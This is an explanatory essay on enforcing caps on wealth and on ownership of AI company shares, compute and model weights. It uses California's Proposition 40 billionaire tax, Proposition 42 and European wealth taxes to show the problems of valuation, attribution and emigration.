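# Enforcing caps on wealth and compute ownership when AI assets are hard to value

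## What a cap must measure and whom it binds

A cap on ownership is a legal limit on how much of an asset a person, company or country may hold. The relevant AI assets are shares in the companies that build AI systems, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run those systems (compute), and the learned numbers that make up trained models (model weights). Many of these are hard to value because neither they nor any close equivalents have a reliable market price.

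A cap fixes the most that anyone may keep, unlike several measures that resemble it. A wealth tax takes a percentage of what a person owns, minus debts, but the person may still own any amount after paying. A break-up, or structural separation, divides one company's businesses among separate companies. If the old shareholders receive shares in each one, their fortunes stay the same size. A transfer of shares to the state puts part of a company into public ownership, but a founder who gives up a tenth of a holding keeps the other nine tenths, however much they come to be worth. A law can combine these tools. A 100% tax on everything above a threshold is in effect a cap, and the excess could go to a public fund.

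### Robeyns's limit on personal wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gave the idea of a wealth limit its current name, limitarianism, and its fullest defence. Robeyns (2023), in *Why Limitarianism?*, defines a "limitarian threshold" as the level of wealth that nobody should exceed, and "excess wealth" as any wealth above it. A government could keep people below the threshold by, for example, regulating pay or limiting inheritance, or it could take the excess afterwards. Claassen and Robeyns (2024), in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?*, use a working figure of 10 million pounds, euros or dollars, and say their argument would be the same at 25 or 100 million.

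Robeyns first based the limit on political equality and unmet urgent needs in *Having Too Much* (2017). The political argument is that very rich people can spend on elections and lobbying without lowering their quality of life, while anyone else who does so has to go without something. This assumes, as Robeyns says openly, that institutions cannot insulate politics from money. The argument from needs is that money should go to relieving poverty or slowing climate change once it no longer improves its owner's life. Robeyns (2025), in *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, adds that many large fortunes have tainted origins, that they are incompatible with ecological sustainability, and that nobody morally deserves to be super-rich.

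Robeyns's limit applies to individual people and counts their money. Some later versions set different limits for different purposes. *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* lists among them a limit on power itself where political equality is at stake. A cap on how many AI chips a company may hold is closer to these later limits than to a limit on money.

In criticizing the proposal, the philosopher Robert Huseby argues that the gap between rich and poor endangers political equality, whether or not anyone has crossed a particular threshold. Robeyns grants that a limit alone is not enough and that the threshold may have to be relative to what others own. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* objects on property-rights grounds that a state's need for some tax revenue does not entitle it to everything above a limit, even if property is only a social convention.

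The objection about incentives matters most in practice. Annemarie van Gaal, a Dutch businesswoman and columnist whom Claassen and Robeyns quote, doubts that entrepreneurs would take large risks if they knew their success had a limit. Claassen and Robeyns answer that a founder could hand over the rights to profit and keep the votes, and they point out that investors already buy shares in Meta without getting much say. But Meta's founder still gains when the share price rises, unlike a founder at the cap. Their answer also weakens the political case for the proposal. Mike Huben, a reader of their essay, pointed out that whoever controls a corporation can still spend its money on influence.

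### The four tasks of enforcement

Suppose a legislature accepts the case for a cap. Its officials then have four jobs.

Enforcing a cap requires identifying the owner. A cap on persons does little if a family can divide a holding among cousins and trusts, so the law needs an attribution rule for deciding when one holder's assets count as another's. The law must also specify whether the cap applies to persons, companies or countries. Under a cap on persons, a company can still grow if it has enough shareholders, and if only companies are capped, one person can own stakes in many of them. A cap on countries requires a decision about whether a data centre belongs to the state where it stands or the state where its owner has its headquarters.

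They must measure the holding, in money or in units.

Enforcing a wealth cap requires transferring the excess to someone able to receive it. With a limit of $10 million per person, a company worth $1.1 trillion would need at least 110,000 private owners, even if none of them had any other wealth. Claassen and Robeyns avoid the search for buyers by letting the founder pay the tax authority in shares instead of cash. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) then holds the shares and may pay dividends to citizens.

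Enforcers must also stop owners from going back over the cap, whether by buying back in or because their remaining holdings grow, and from escaping it by moving abroad. A reader of Claassen and Robeyns's essay asked how a country would prevent such moves without strict economic controls.

### Stock, compute and weights compared

How hard each job is depends on the asset.

| | Company stock | Compute | Model weights |
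|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Share registers give a number, though options and convertible notes blur the total | Officials can count chips or measure electrical power | The number of copies may be unknown even to the developer |
| Pricing | An exchange price if listed, the last funding round if not | Purchase prices and rents | No open market; only estimates of future earnings |
| Moving | A change in a register | Freight for the chips, but remote use needs only a network | A file transfer |
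| Copying | Impossible for the holder | Impossible without making new chips | Nearly free, and the original stays in place |

Compute seems the easiest asset to police because the hardware is heavy, expensive and uses a lot of power, but its owner and its user are often different companies. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, another AI developer, owns the data centre. A cap on owned chips would count all of these chips toward xAI's limit and none toward Anthropic's. The rent still provides a price for the compute, at most about $5,700 per chip per month.

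Making owners surrender what they hold above a cap does little when the asset is model weights, because a developer, unlike a shareholder, can hand over a copy and still have the model. A cap on weights would have to require deletion, and officials would have to check that no other copy survived.

### Value caps and share caps

A legislature can define a cap in two ways. A value cap sets the limit in money, such as $1 billion per person. A share cap sets it as a percentage or a physical quantity, such as 10% of a company's shares or 100,000 chips. To enforce a value cap, officials have to know what the assets are worth, whereas a share cap only requires them to count the shares or chips.

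A cap on the share of a company that someone may own doesn't limit how much that share is worth. Someone who keeps 5% of a company while it grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion stays within a 5% share cap, even though their stake grows from $5 billion to $50 billion. A share cap therefore suits a legislature worried about control of a company, and a value cap suits one worried about the size of fortunes.

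A percentage cap on ownership needs a total share count, and that total depends on which shares are included. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined the final prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026. The company would have 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, or 18.1 billion including every share that its options, staff awards and convertible notes could still produce. At the $83 offer price, the company would be worth $1.10 trillion by the first count and $1.51 trillion by the second. News reports differed in the same way a day later. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the company's value at the first day's close at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Multiplying the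 closing price of about $97 by the larger and smaller share counts gives roughly these two figures.

Anthropic's contracts already contain a small share cap. Amazon holds notes that convert into Anthropic shares, and a 12% ownership limit restricts how many can convert at any moment. The rest remain notes and convert at the end of each quarter as the limit allows. After the offering, Amazon had 14.6% of the outstanding shares. It would have 23.6% if every note converted, and about 19% on the widest count of all shares, notes included. A public official enforcing a 20% ceiling could find Amazon above or below it, depending on whether notes that will become shares are counted as shares.

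### How private companies are priced

When shares trade on an exchange, officials can apply a value cap by multiplying the owner's shares by the market price. For a private company, they must first find a price. The usual method takes the price per share that investors paid in the latest funding round and multiplies it by the company's total number of shares. According to the share-trading platform Forge Global, investors put $41.3 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. They bought about 4% of the company, and the price they paid set the value of the other 96%. A new price also changes the accounts of companies that already own shares. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier round had given Amazon a paper gain of $12.3 billion on its existing Anthropic stake.

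The method overstates what many holders have, because new investors usually buy preferred shares. These carry a liquidation preference, a right to get a set sum back in a sale before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Redwood Valuation's *California's Billionaire Tax Is Headed to the Ballot* (2026) gives the example of a company valued at $1 billion with 100 million shares, or $10 a share. An early investor with 20 million shares appears to own $200 million. But the latest investors have a right to the first $1 billion of any sale, so the early investor would get nothing if the company sold today for $1 billion. The early investor's shares would still be worth something because the company might later sell for more, and appraisers use option-pricing models to estimate their value.

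Redwood sells valuations, and it chose an extreme case. The preference on Anthropic's May shares returned investors' money only once. Even if all the $118 billion in total funding that Forge Global lists for Anthropic had ranked ahead of the ordinary shares, it would have equaled about an eighth of the $965 billion valuation. The distortion is worst in companies that have raised a lot of money relative to their value.

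Young companies are hard to value because their value is often an average over very different possible outcomes, none of them close to that average. Ignoring interest and any discount for risk, a start-up with a 5% chance of becoming worth $100 billion and a 95% chance of failing completely is worth $5 billion today. An appraiser who thinks the chance of success is 4% will value it at $4 billion, and no evidence available now can settle which estimate is right. Large companies have a milder form of the problem. PitchBook (2026) calculated that justifying Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. With a margin below 35%, its estimate of fair value fell by 70% to 81%.

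Outsiders also lack the information they need to value a firm. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when a firm's worth lies in proprietary technology, publishing enough detail for others to judge it can destroy some of that worth. Resales between private investors help only a little. In July 2026 they implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, but Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that almost nobody was willing to sell. Even the two parties to a contract can value it differently. Cape Fear Advisors found that before the flotation, Amazon carried its convertible notes from Anthropic at $146.2 billion on its books, while Anthropic carried the same notes at $130.5 billion.

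### What a market price settles

Once a company is floated, its shares have a market price, but a cap must still specify which day's price to use. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each agreed to buy $1 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price of $83, or 12.05 million shares apiece. On 19 November 2026 the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so each stake was worth $1.34 billion at the open and $1.17 billion at the close. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reports that five days later the stock closed at $81.91, after touching $75.61, which made each stake worth $987 million. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reports that it then recovered to a high of $123.20. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that the shares stood 45% above the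 offer price on 4 December, which made each stake worth about $1.45 billion.

If a person with that stake were subject to a $1 billion value cap, and officials enforced it at the first day's close, the owner would have to give up 1.76 million shares. By 24 November the remaining shares would be worth $843 million, well under the limit, and the owner would have a fair complaint. By 4 December they would be worth about $1.24 billion, over the limit again. Averaging prices over a year would smooth out these swings, but it could also force someone to surrender value that had since disappeared. A share cap would have required nothing of this owner on any of those days, because the number of shares never changed.

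### A tax against a growing fortune

Since a tax also needs a valuation, a legislature might wonder why it should not simply tax large fortunes and skip the cap. The answer depends on growth. A one-time tax at rate t leaves a fraction 1 − t of a fortune. If the fortune grows at rate g a year, it regains its old size after n years, where

(1 − t)(1 + g)ⁿ = 1, so n = −ln(1 − t) / ln(1 + g).

A fortune growing 20% a year recovers from a 5% tax in 0.28 years, or just under three and a half months. The tax still raises money for the state and leaves the fortune 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, but it does not hold the fortune below any particular level.

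If a fortune grows at a yearly rate g, a yearly tax at rate t on its value at the start of each year reduces its growth rate to g − t, so the fortune shrinks only if t is larger than g. At 20% growth, the break-even tax rate is therefore 20%, or 16.7% if officials assess the fortune at the end of the year, after the growth. A 5% tax at the same growth rate lengthens the time a fortune takes to double from just under four years to about five. A $1 billion cap on a $10 billion fortune removes $9 billion at once and, if the remaining $1 billion keeps growing at 20%, another $200 million every year after that.

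Valuation errors also matter far more under the cap than under a tax. Suppose officials value that $10 billion fortune at $12 billion. Under a 5% tax, the owner overpays by $100 million. Under the $1 billion cap, the owner owes $11 billion in cash, more than the whole fortune. Payment in shares limits the loss, because the owner keeps one twelfth of them, with a true value of $833 million instead of $1 billion.

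## California's Proposition 40 and the value of founders' shares

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, the 2026 Billionaire Tax Act, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on each billionaire's wealth. Officials would have had to value the fortunes of the state's technology founders. Although the measure was a tax, not a cap, its drafters faced most of the problems that a value cap raises. They had to write rules for when one person's assets count as another's, how to price shares that nobody trades, and how to treat owners who move away.

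SEIU-UHW, a union of health-care workers, sponsored the measure to make up for federal health funding that the state expected to lose. Darien Shanske, a tax law professor at UC Davis, developed it with the law professors Brian Galle and David Gamage and the economist Emmanuel Saez, according to his interview for Stanford Law School's *The Politics and Promise of a Billionaire Tax*. The valuation firm Stout explains that California's constitution limits taxes on intangible property such as shares to 0.4%, so an ordinary statute was not enough and the measure had to amend the constitution too.

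### Whose wealth the Act counted

The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* prints the Act in full. The Act applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so someone who moved to Texas in March would still have owed the tax. It measured wealth on 31 December 2026.

The tax applied to fortunes above $1 billion. At $1.1 billion and above, it took 5% of the whole fortune, including the first billion. Between those two amounts, the rate rose from zero by a tenth of a percentage point for every $2 million. A fortune of exactly $1 billion owed nothing, one of $1.05 billion owed $26.25 million, and one of $1.1 billion owed $55 million. Within that band, each extra dollar of assessed wealth cost the owner about 55 cents on average, compared with five cents above $1.1 billion, so a valuation error there had more than half the effect it would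 have under a cap.

Owners could exclude land and buildings they held directly, but not real estate held through a company, according to BDO's *California’s Billionaire Tax Proposal Would Allow Sweeping, One-Time Taxation*. They could also exclude pensions, most retirement accounts, and physical goods that spent at least 270 days of 2026 outside the state. For art, vehicles, intellectual property and similar assets, the first $5 million in total was exempt. Beyond that, any item worth more than $1 million needed a certified appraisal. Model weights would rarely have needed such an appraisal, because companies own them. The tax would have captured their value only through the price of the company's shares.

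The attribution rules were strict. A married couple counted as one person, and a spouse's worldwide assets were included even if the spouse lived in another state. Gifts worth more than $1 million made after 15 October 2025 still counted as the giver's wealth. Charitable pledges made after that date did not reduce a person's taxable wealth, and neither did debts to relatives. The tax board could disregard any transaction made mainly to avoid the tax.

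Some of these rules probably covered too much. Jared Walczak criticized the tax at length in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes. He noticed that anyone who moved property into certain trusts during 2026 would have had to count everything the trust held, including property already there. The rules also had a gap. Two unmarried partners with $990 million each would have owed nothing, but they would have owed $99 million if they married.

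Owners could pay the tax in full in 2027 or in five equal yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. If the tax is 5% of wealth and the owner pays one percentage point each year, the charge applies to balances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which adds 0.75 points and brings the total to 5.75%. Paying in instalments was a cheap loan for a founder whose shares were growing 20% a year, but it was dangerous if the shares fell, because the tax was still based on their value on 31 December 2026.

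### Pricing a private company

Listed shares were simple. The Act presumed that they were worth their market price on the valuation date. Private firms have no quoted prices, as the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes in its criticism of the Act, so the drafters supplied a formula instead:

value of the stake = s × (B + 7.5 × P)

Here s is the percentage of the company that the taxpayer owns, B is the company's book value (its assets minus its debts, as its accounts record them), and P is its average yearly profit over three years. If the company lost money on average, P counts as zero.

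For an AI developer, this formula would usually give a figure far below what investors pay. Accounting rules make companies write off most research spending immediately, so the books leave out much of what a trained model is worth, and many AI developers have lost money. The formula would value a company with a book value of $20 billion and no profits at $20 billion, even if a recent funding round had valued it at $100 billion.

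The drafters anticipated this and added a floor. A company could not be valued at less than its valuation in any funding round or other sale of its equity within two years of the valuation date, unless the taxpayer had "clear and convincing evidence" that the figure was significantly too high. In the example, the floor raises the valuation from $20 billion to $100 billion. For companies like this one, the formula hardly matters, and the tax depends on the last price a venture investor agreed to pay.

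Walczak argues that the rules systematically overvalue private businesses. They allowed no discount for a minority stake or for shares that are hard to sell, and the funding-round floor treats every share as if it had the special rights that new investors get. The second complaint is sound, as Redwood Valuation's example of liquidation preferences shows. The floor would also have been too high if the market fell after the round. But the rules could also undervalue a business. If the market rose or the company's prospects improved after its last round, the floor would have stayed at the old price, and the tax board would have needed clear and convincing evidence of its own to set a higher value.

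The time limit was also loosely worded. Walczak takes "within two years of the valuation date" to mean the two years before it, but the phrase could also mean the two years after, and the board had ten years to challenge a return. An owner who filed in 2027 might not have known whether a funding round in 2028 could increase the tax owed.

### The voting-share presumption

The most contested rule concerned s, the owner's percentage. If an interest in a private company carried votes, the Act presumed that the taxpayer owned a percentage of the company at least equal to their percentage of the votes. Founders often hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares with the same claim on profits, so their percentage of the votes can be far higher than the percentage of the company they own.

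Suppose a founder holds 3% of the shares and 30% of the votes in a private company worth $100 billion. If the stake is valued by shares, it is worth $3 billion and the tax is $150 million. Valuing it by votes treats the founder as owning 30% of the company, or $30 billion, and raises the tax to $1.5 billion, which is half of what the stake would sell for.

In general, if e is the founder's percentage of the shares and v the percentage of the votes, the tax as a fraction of the stake's real value is

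5% × v / e.

Under the voting-share rule, founders whose percentage of the votes is twenty times their percentage of the equity would owe a tax equal to their whole stake. Walczak calculated that if the rule applied to listed companies, Tony Xu of DoorDash would owe $2.62 billion on a holding worth $2.41 billion, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose votes match his shares, would owe 5% of his holding.

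Selling shares to pay the wealth tax triggers capital gains tax, so a founder would have to sell more than the wealth tax itself. Walczak's figures imply that a founder whose shares had cost almost nothing would need to sell about $1.59 of stock to pay each dollar of wealth tax. The founder in the example would have to sell roughly $2.4 billion of a $3 billion stake. If the shares sold carried the votes, the founder would also lose most of their control.

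Such a rule has a reasonable motive. Votes are recorded in a company's charter, while rights to profit can be held through side contracts or by relatives, where officials may not find them. A presumption based on votes forces the owner to produce the paperwork. Under the Act, a taxpayer who showed by clear and convincing evidence that the presumption substantially overstated the stake could use a certified appraisal instead. A founder with a share register showing 3% should have been able to meet that test, and Walczak concedes that Xu would almost certainly have won. The $1.5 billion in the example is therefore the starting figure in a dispute with the tax board, and probably not what the founder would finally have paid.

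Walczak was less confident about founders with a smaller gap between votes and shares. The drafters knew that voting power often exceeds ownership and still made votes the default, so a court might hesitate to set the default aside except in extreme cases. Stout also saw a difficulty in requiring the owner to show that the presumption misstated the holding's "actual value," because the Act never defined that term. Stout presumed that it meant fair market value.

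### The dispute over listed companies

Most of the public argument was about founders of listed companies, whose fortunes are larger and better known. Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said the tax would confiscate as much as half of some of these fortunes. In *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox (2026) also thought the rate might be far above 5% for several prominent billionaires.

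The drafters replied in a memo that this claim was false (introduced in TaxProf Blog, *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly Traded Companies*, 2026). Galle, Gamage and Shanske also promised in an open letter that nobody would pay tax on more than the market value of their holdings (reported in Sosa, *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*, 2026). Galle told Sosa that "no one is going to be subject to voting shares." He added that if a dispute reached court, the judge would rely on the proponents' public statements about their intent.

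The voting presumption did not apply to "publicly traded assets", which the Act defined as assets that trade on an exchange or a similar market, plus any others whose value the tax board found "readily ascertainable through similar means". Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, pointed out that a founder's super-voting shares do not trade anywhere and turn into ordinary shares when the founder sells them. On a plain reading, the voting presumption therefore applies to those shares even if the company is publicly traded. Walczak accepted that the drafters had not meant this, but their intention was not in the text, and an initiative cannot be cleaned up through amendments as an ordinary bill can.

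Stout took a middle position. It thought the drafters' assertion was "far from clear" from the statutory language, but saw a strong case for treating the two classes alike where super-voting shares have the same economic rights as the traded ones and convert into them freely. Equal treatment seems the most likely outcome in that case, because a share that its owner can exchange one for one with a share quoted at $600 has a readily ascertainable value of at least $600. The tax board could have settled the matter, but its spokesman told Sosa that it does not comment on proposed initiatives.

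The drafters' answer did not help founders of private companies. Their shares had no market price, so the presumption clearly applied, and the founders had to rebut it with an appraisal.

### The risk of disagreeing with the tax board

An appraisal also exposed the owner to a penalty. If the tax shown on a return fell short of the correct amount by more than 20% of the tax shown, and by more than $1 million, the owner owed a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. The penalty rose to 40% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeded both 40% of the tax shown and $10 million. The board could also fine the appraiser up to 2% or 4% of the shortfall.

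Suppose the founder with 3% of the shares and 30% of the votes files an appraisal based on shares and pays $150 million, but the board later values the stake by votes instead. The founder would then owe another $1.35 billion in tax and a penalty of up to $540 million, for a total of up to $2.04 billion, including the $150 million already paid. That is 68% of the stake. The appraiser could owe $54 million.

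The Act allowed for some honest disagreement over valuations, although Walczak writes that it did not. A taxpayer who disclosed the relevant facts and had a reasonable basis for the valuation could remove the disputed amount from the penalty calculation, and a founder who attached the share register would surely have qualified. Walczak's example also falls just short of the penalty threshold. In it, an appraiser values a business at $5 billion, the board says $6 billion, and the owner pays a $10 million penalty. The shortfall is $50 million, exactly 20% of the tax shown, but the penalty required more than 20%.

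The worry about appraisers is better founded. Stout reads the Act as giving them none of the taxpayer's explicit defenses and setting no overall limit on their fines. Some national firms, it reported, were likely to refuse the work. Since an appraisal was the only way out of the default valuation, a shortage of willing appraisers would have left some owners with a presumption that everyone knew to be wrong. Those who did take the work would have had a reason to aim high. (Stout sells valuations, but a firm in that position has more to gain from a complicated tax than from scaring clients away.)

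### Deferral accounts

The Act offered founders short of cash an alternative, the optional deferral account. Galle, Gamage and Shanske had developed the idea in their academic writing, and the Act's definitions use their name for it, an "unliquidated tax reserve account". The Act's findings also cite their article *Money Moves* (2025) as evidence that states can tax the very rich.

To defer the tax on private shares, a founder signs a contract with the state and attaches the shares to an account. Like a silent partner, the state then collects 5% of any money the founder takes out of those shares through a dividend or a sale. The contract still applies if the founder leaves California, and at death the estate must settle whatever remains.

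If the founder with the $3 billion stake owns no listed assets and sells after the company triples in value, the state gets 5% of $9 billion, or $450 million, instead of $150 million in 2027. If the company fails, the state gets nothing and the founder owes nothing. A state with a claim to 5% of the proceeds does not have to estimate a start-up's chances of success, which is the hardest valuation problem. The founder also avoids paying tax on wealth that later disappears.

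The arrangement still required a valuation at its start and its end, though. To open an account, a founder had to show that the tax would exceed the total value of their listed assets, and calculating the tax requires a value for the private shares. A rough value is enough if the founder has few listed assets, but not if they have more. For example, if the founder also owns $100 million of listed stock, the tax on the combined $3.1 billion is $155 million, and only the $55 million that the listed stock cannot cover may go into the account. The fraction of the company that $55 million represents depends on the company's value.

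With $200 million of listed stock, the same founder would have owed $160 million and narrowly failed to qualify. But selling all of that stock might have raised only about $126 million after capital gains tax, a problem Walczak identified. The founder would have had to pay in instalments.

An arm's-length sale would eventually supply a real price, but a founder who closed the account while keeping the shares, or who died still holding them, would not have one. In those cases the Act applied its ordinary valuation rules, including the voting presumption. If the founder in the example died when the company was worth $300 billion, the estate's starting bill would be 5% of $90 billion, or $4.5 billion, which is again half of the founder's $9 billion stake. The account therefore removed the need for a valuation only if the owner eventually sold. Otherwise it just postponed the valuation, and founders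 who want to keep control are the least likely to sell.

The device also depends on the tax being proportional. The state can fix its claim at 5% today without knowing what the shares are worth, because the rate is the same at any value. But the fraction that a $1 billion cap takes depends on the value of the stake. It takes 75% of a $4 billion stake and 80% of a $5 billion one. A government could write a contract that gives it everything above $1 billion when the owner sells, but until then the owner would keep the entire fortune and all of the votes, and would have a strong incentive never to sell. Other proposals would require the owner to hand over some of the shares, which would at least transfer ownership immediately.

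### Revenue and departures

The union said that the tax would raise $100 billion. The Act's findings put the wealth of about 200 Californian billionaires at over $2 trillion, and 5% of $2 trillion is $100 billion. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) provides revenue estimates on the supporters' side and discloses that Saez gave unpaid advice on the initiative's design. According to a Cal State Fullerton report, the drafters assumed that avoidance would cost only 10% because about 72% of the wealth was in listed stock, there were few enough taxpayers to audit each one, and the residence date had passed before anyone could react to a campaign.

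But people had reacted before the date. The Act disregarded gifts made after 15 October 2025, so billionaires could no longer avoid the tax by giving shares to relatives. They still had eleven weeks, until the end of December, to avoid it entirely by leaving California.

Sosa counted at least six high-profile billionaires who left while the proposal was in the news, including the investors Peter Thiel and David Sacks. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved some of their business interests to Nevada, and Walczak says that both men reportedly left before 1 January. Joshua Rauh and colleagues, whose work Cal State Fullerton summarizes, matched the Forbes list of billionaires against news reports and property records. They found that about 30% of the tax base had left the state before the initiative qualified for the ballot. If the original base was $2 trillion, that loss would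 cut the yield from $100 billion to $70 billion, before any reductions from valuation disputes.

The 30% figure is easy to misread. The initiative qualified in June 2026, and anyone who left between January and June still owed the tax. Opening an office in Miami also does not end a person's tax residence in California, and the tax board would have contested some of these moves. The figure is a share of wealth, so it is a poor measure of how many people left. Walczak valued Page's and Brin's Alphabet shares at $452 billion in January 2026, more than a fifth of the $2 trillion, so two men could account for most of the loss. Studies of European wealth taxes are a better guide to how often rich people emigrate, but they offer no guidance for a state whose tax depends so heavily on two households.

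Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, said he would remain in California for eight years, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Meta agreed to help him cover the bill so that he could keep his stake in the company. An owner with that much influence over a company could arrange to pay even a large tax and keep control.

### The campaign against the tax

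Hwang (2026) reports in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. One committee, Building a Better California, raised over $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. The committee also backed a rival measure, Proposition 42, so news outlets' totals for the two campaigns overlap.

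The campaign was a good investment for the people paying for it. A 5% tax on Brin's Alphabet shares, at Walczak's valuation, would have come to $11.7 billion even without the voting presumption. Spending $100 million to avoid a bill that size is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the tax by a single percentage point. Brin may already have escaped the tax by moving, but the campaign would still have insured him against a tax board that disagreed. And $100 million was less than 0.05% of the shares' value, which closely fits Robeyns's point that the very rich can buy political influence without giving anything up.

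A cap would give them far more reason to fight. A $1 billion limit would take about $233 billion from a holding of that size, so lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth about $2.3 billion to the owner.

The opponents' money worked partly by making the union use up its own. Opponents drafted several rival initiatives, and *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) reports that these forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures. The union then had little left to answer advertisements that presented the tax as a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

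It is hard to know how many votes the opponents' ten-to-one spending advantage moved. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from early on, as did usual Democratic allies such as Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that the union's offer in June to cut the rate to 2% did not satisfy Newsom's office. Spending did not always succeed, since voters rejected one of the two rival measures the billionaires got onto the ballot. Californians also extended a tax increase on high incomes the same day, so hostility to taxing the rich does not explain the result. The Associated Press called the defeat of Proposition 40 on 9 November, with 52.8% against and 47.2% in favor, a margin small enough that the spending advantage could easily have made the difference.

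### Proposition 42 and the ban on wealth taxes

Proposition 42, the rival measure that passed, may matter for longer than the failed tax. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires put $159 million behind the measure, which the campaign promoted as protection for pensions and savings. Its lead shrank during the count and stood at 2.6 points when the Associated Press called the result on 13 November, with about 96% of votes counted. The secretary of state has until 11 December to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

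Proposition 42 adds an article to the state constitution that forbids any new state tax on the "ownership or control" of personal property, expressly including business interests, digital assets and intellectual property (GrowSF, *Annotated Legal Text*). The ban covers company stock, chips and model weights, but not real estate. Taxes that California already collected by the end of 2025 may continue. The article also bans most retroactive taxes, including any that depend on where a person lived before the tax took effect. A future tax therefore could not use a residence date like Proposition 40's, and billionaires would have until the day the tax became law to leave the state.

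Voters can repeal the ban through another ballot measure, but the legislature cannot. The union says it plans to try again in 2028 if the state does not find the health funding some other way. It would then have to persuade voters to undo a constitutional protection as well as approve a tax. Yu and colleagues note that the ban also stops Democratic legislators who disliked Proposition 40's drafting from writing a better version.

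A 100% tax on wealth above a threshold, the simplest form of value cap, is now unconstitutional in California, but a share cap may still be allowed. Proposition 42 uses the state constitution's existing definition of a tax, which covers nearly any compulsory payment to the state. A law that made founders give shares to a public fund could well count as a tax under that definition. But a law that limited anyone to 10% of an AI company's votes, and made them sell the rest to other investors at the market price, would collect nothing for the state, so it may not count as a tax. Proposition 42 does not bind Congress, which could still pass either kind of cap.

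## What European wealth taxes show about valuation and emigration

In 1990, twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxed their residents' net wealth every year. Only four still did in 2017, according to the OECD, and France replaced its tax with a narrower one on real estate in 2018. Norway, Spain and Switzerland have kept theirs. Rates were usually around 1% or 2%, so none of these taxes limited what anyone could own. But they required officials to value private companies and track rich residents every year, as a value cap would.

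Supporters of repeal usually argued that the taxes drove capital abroad, cost a lot to administer and raised little. In 2016 revenue ranged from 0.2% of GDP in Spain to 1.0% in Switzerland. Private wealth had grown enormously since the 1970s, but revenue stayed flat or fell in most countries. The OECD attributes this to changes in the taxes' design, outdated property values, and avoidance and evasion. The Economics Observatory also puts much of the blame on design and administration, and finds limited evidence for the economic damage that opponents cited.

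Sweden's wealth tax, which ended in 2007, had especially broad exemptions. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) explains that from 1991 the tax exempted shares in unlisted companies, and that people who owned more than a quarter of a private business paid nothing on their stake. A cap with the same exemptions would miss nearly every AI founder whose company has not gone public.

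### Book value in Norway

Norway does tax private companies. Its tax starts at a fairly low level of wealth, so in practice every company needs a value every year. *Designing Net Wealth Taxes* (Skar, Traini and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is why lawmakers chose such a simple method. The company adds up its recorded assets, subtracts its debts, and divides the result among its shares. The tax then counts 80% of that figure. All shares get the same value, whatever votes or dividends they carry, according to Mondaq's *How will the valuation of different share classes be affected?* A founder's super-voting shares therefore count for no more than anyone else's, which is the opposite of California's voting presumption.

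Like the book value in California's formula, this figure leaves out know-how and intellectual property the company developed itself. Suppose a start-up raises NOK 500 million (about €45 million) at a valuation of NOK 5 billion, and the founder keeps 20% of the shares, worth NOK 1 billion at that price. The cash counts as an asset until the company spends NOK 450 million of it on salaries and rented chips to train a model. The model doesn't appear in the accounts, so the company's net assets fall to NOK 50 million.

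Frøseth (2026), in *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework*, gives the current rates as 1.0% on wealth above NOK 1.9 million and 1.1% above NOK 21.5 million. If the founder owns nothing else, the tax is as follows.

| | Taxable value of the stake | Yearly tax |
|---|---|---|
| Before training the model | NOK 80 million | NOK 840,000 |
| After training the model | NOK 8 million | NOK 61,000 |
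| After training, using the investors' price | NOK 800 million | NOK 8.8 million |

Training the model cuts the founder's tax by 93%, even though the investors were presumably paying for the model. The funding-round floor in California's draft would have covered this case.

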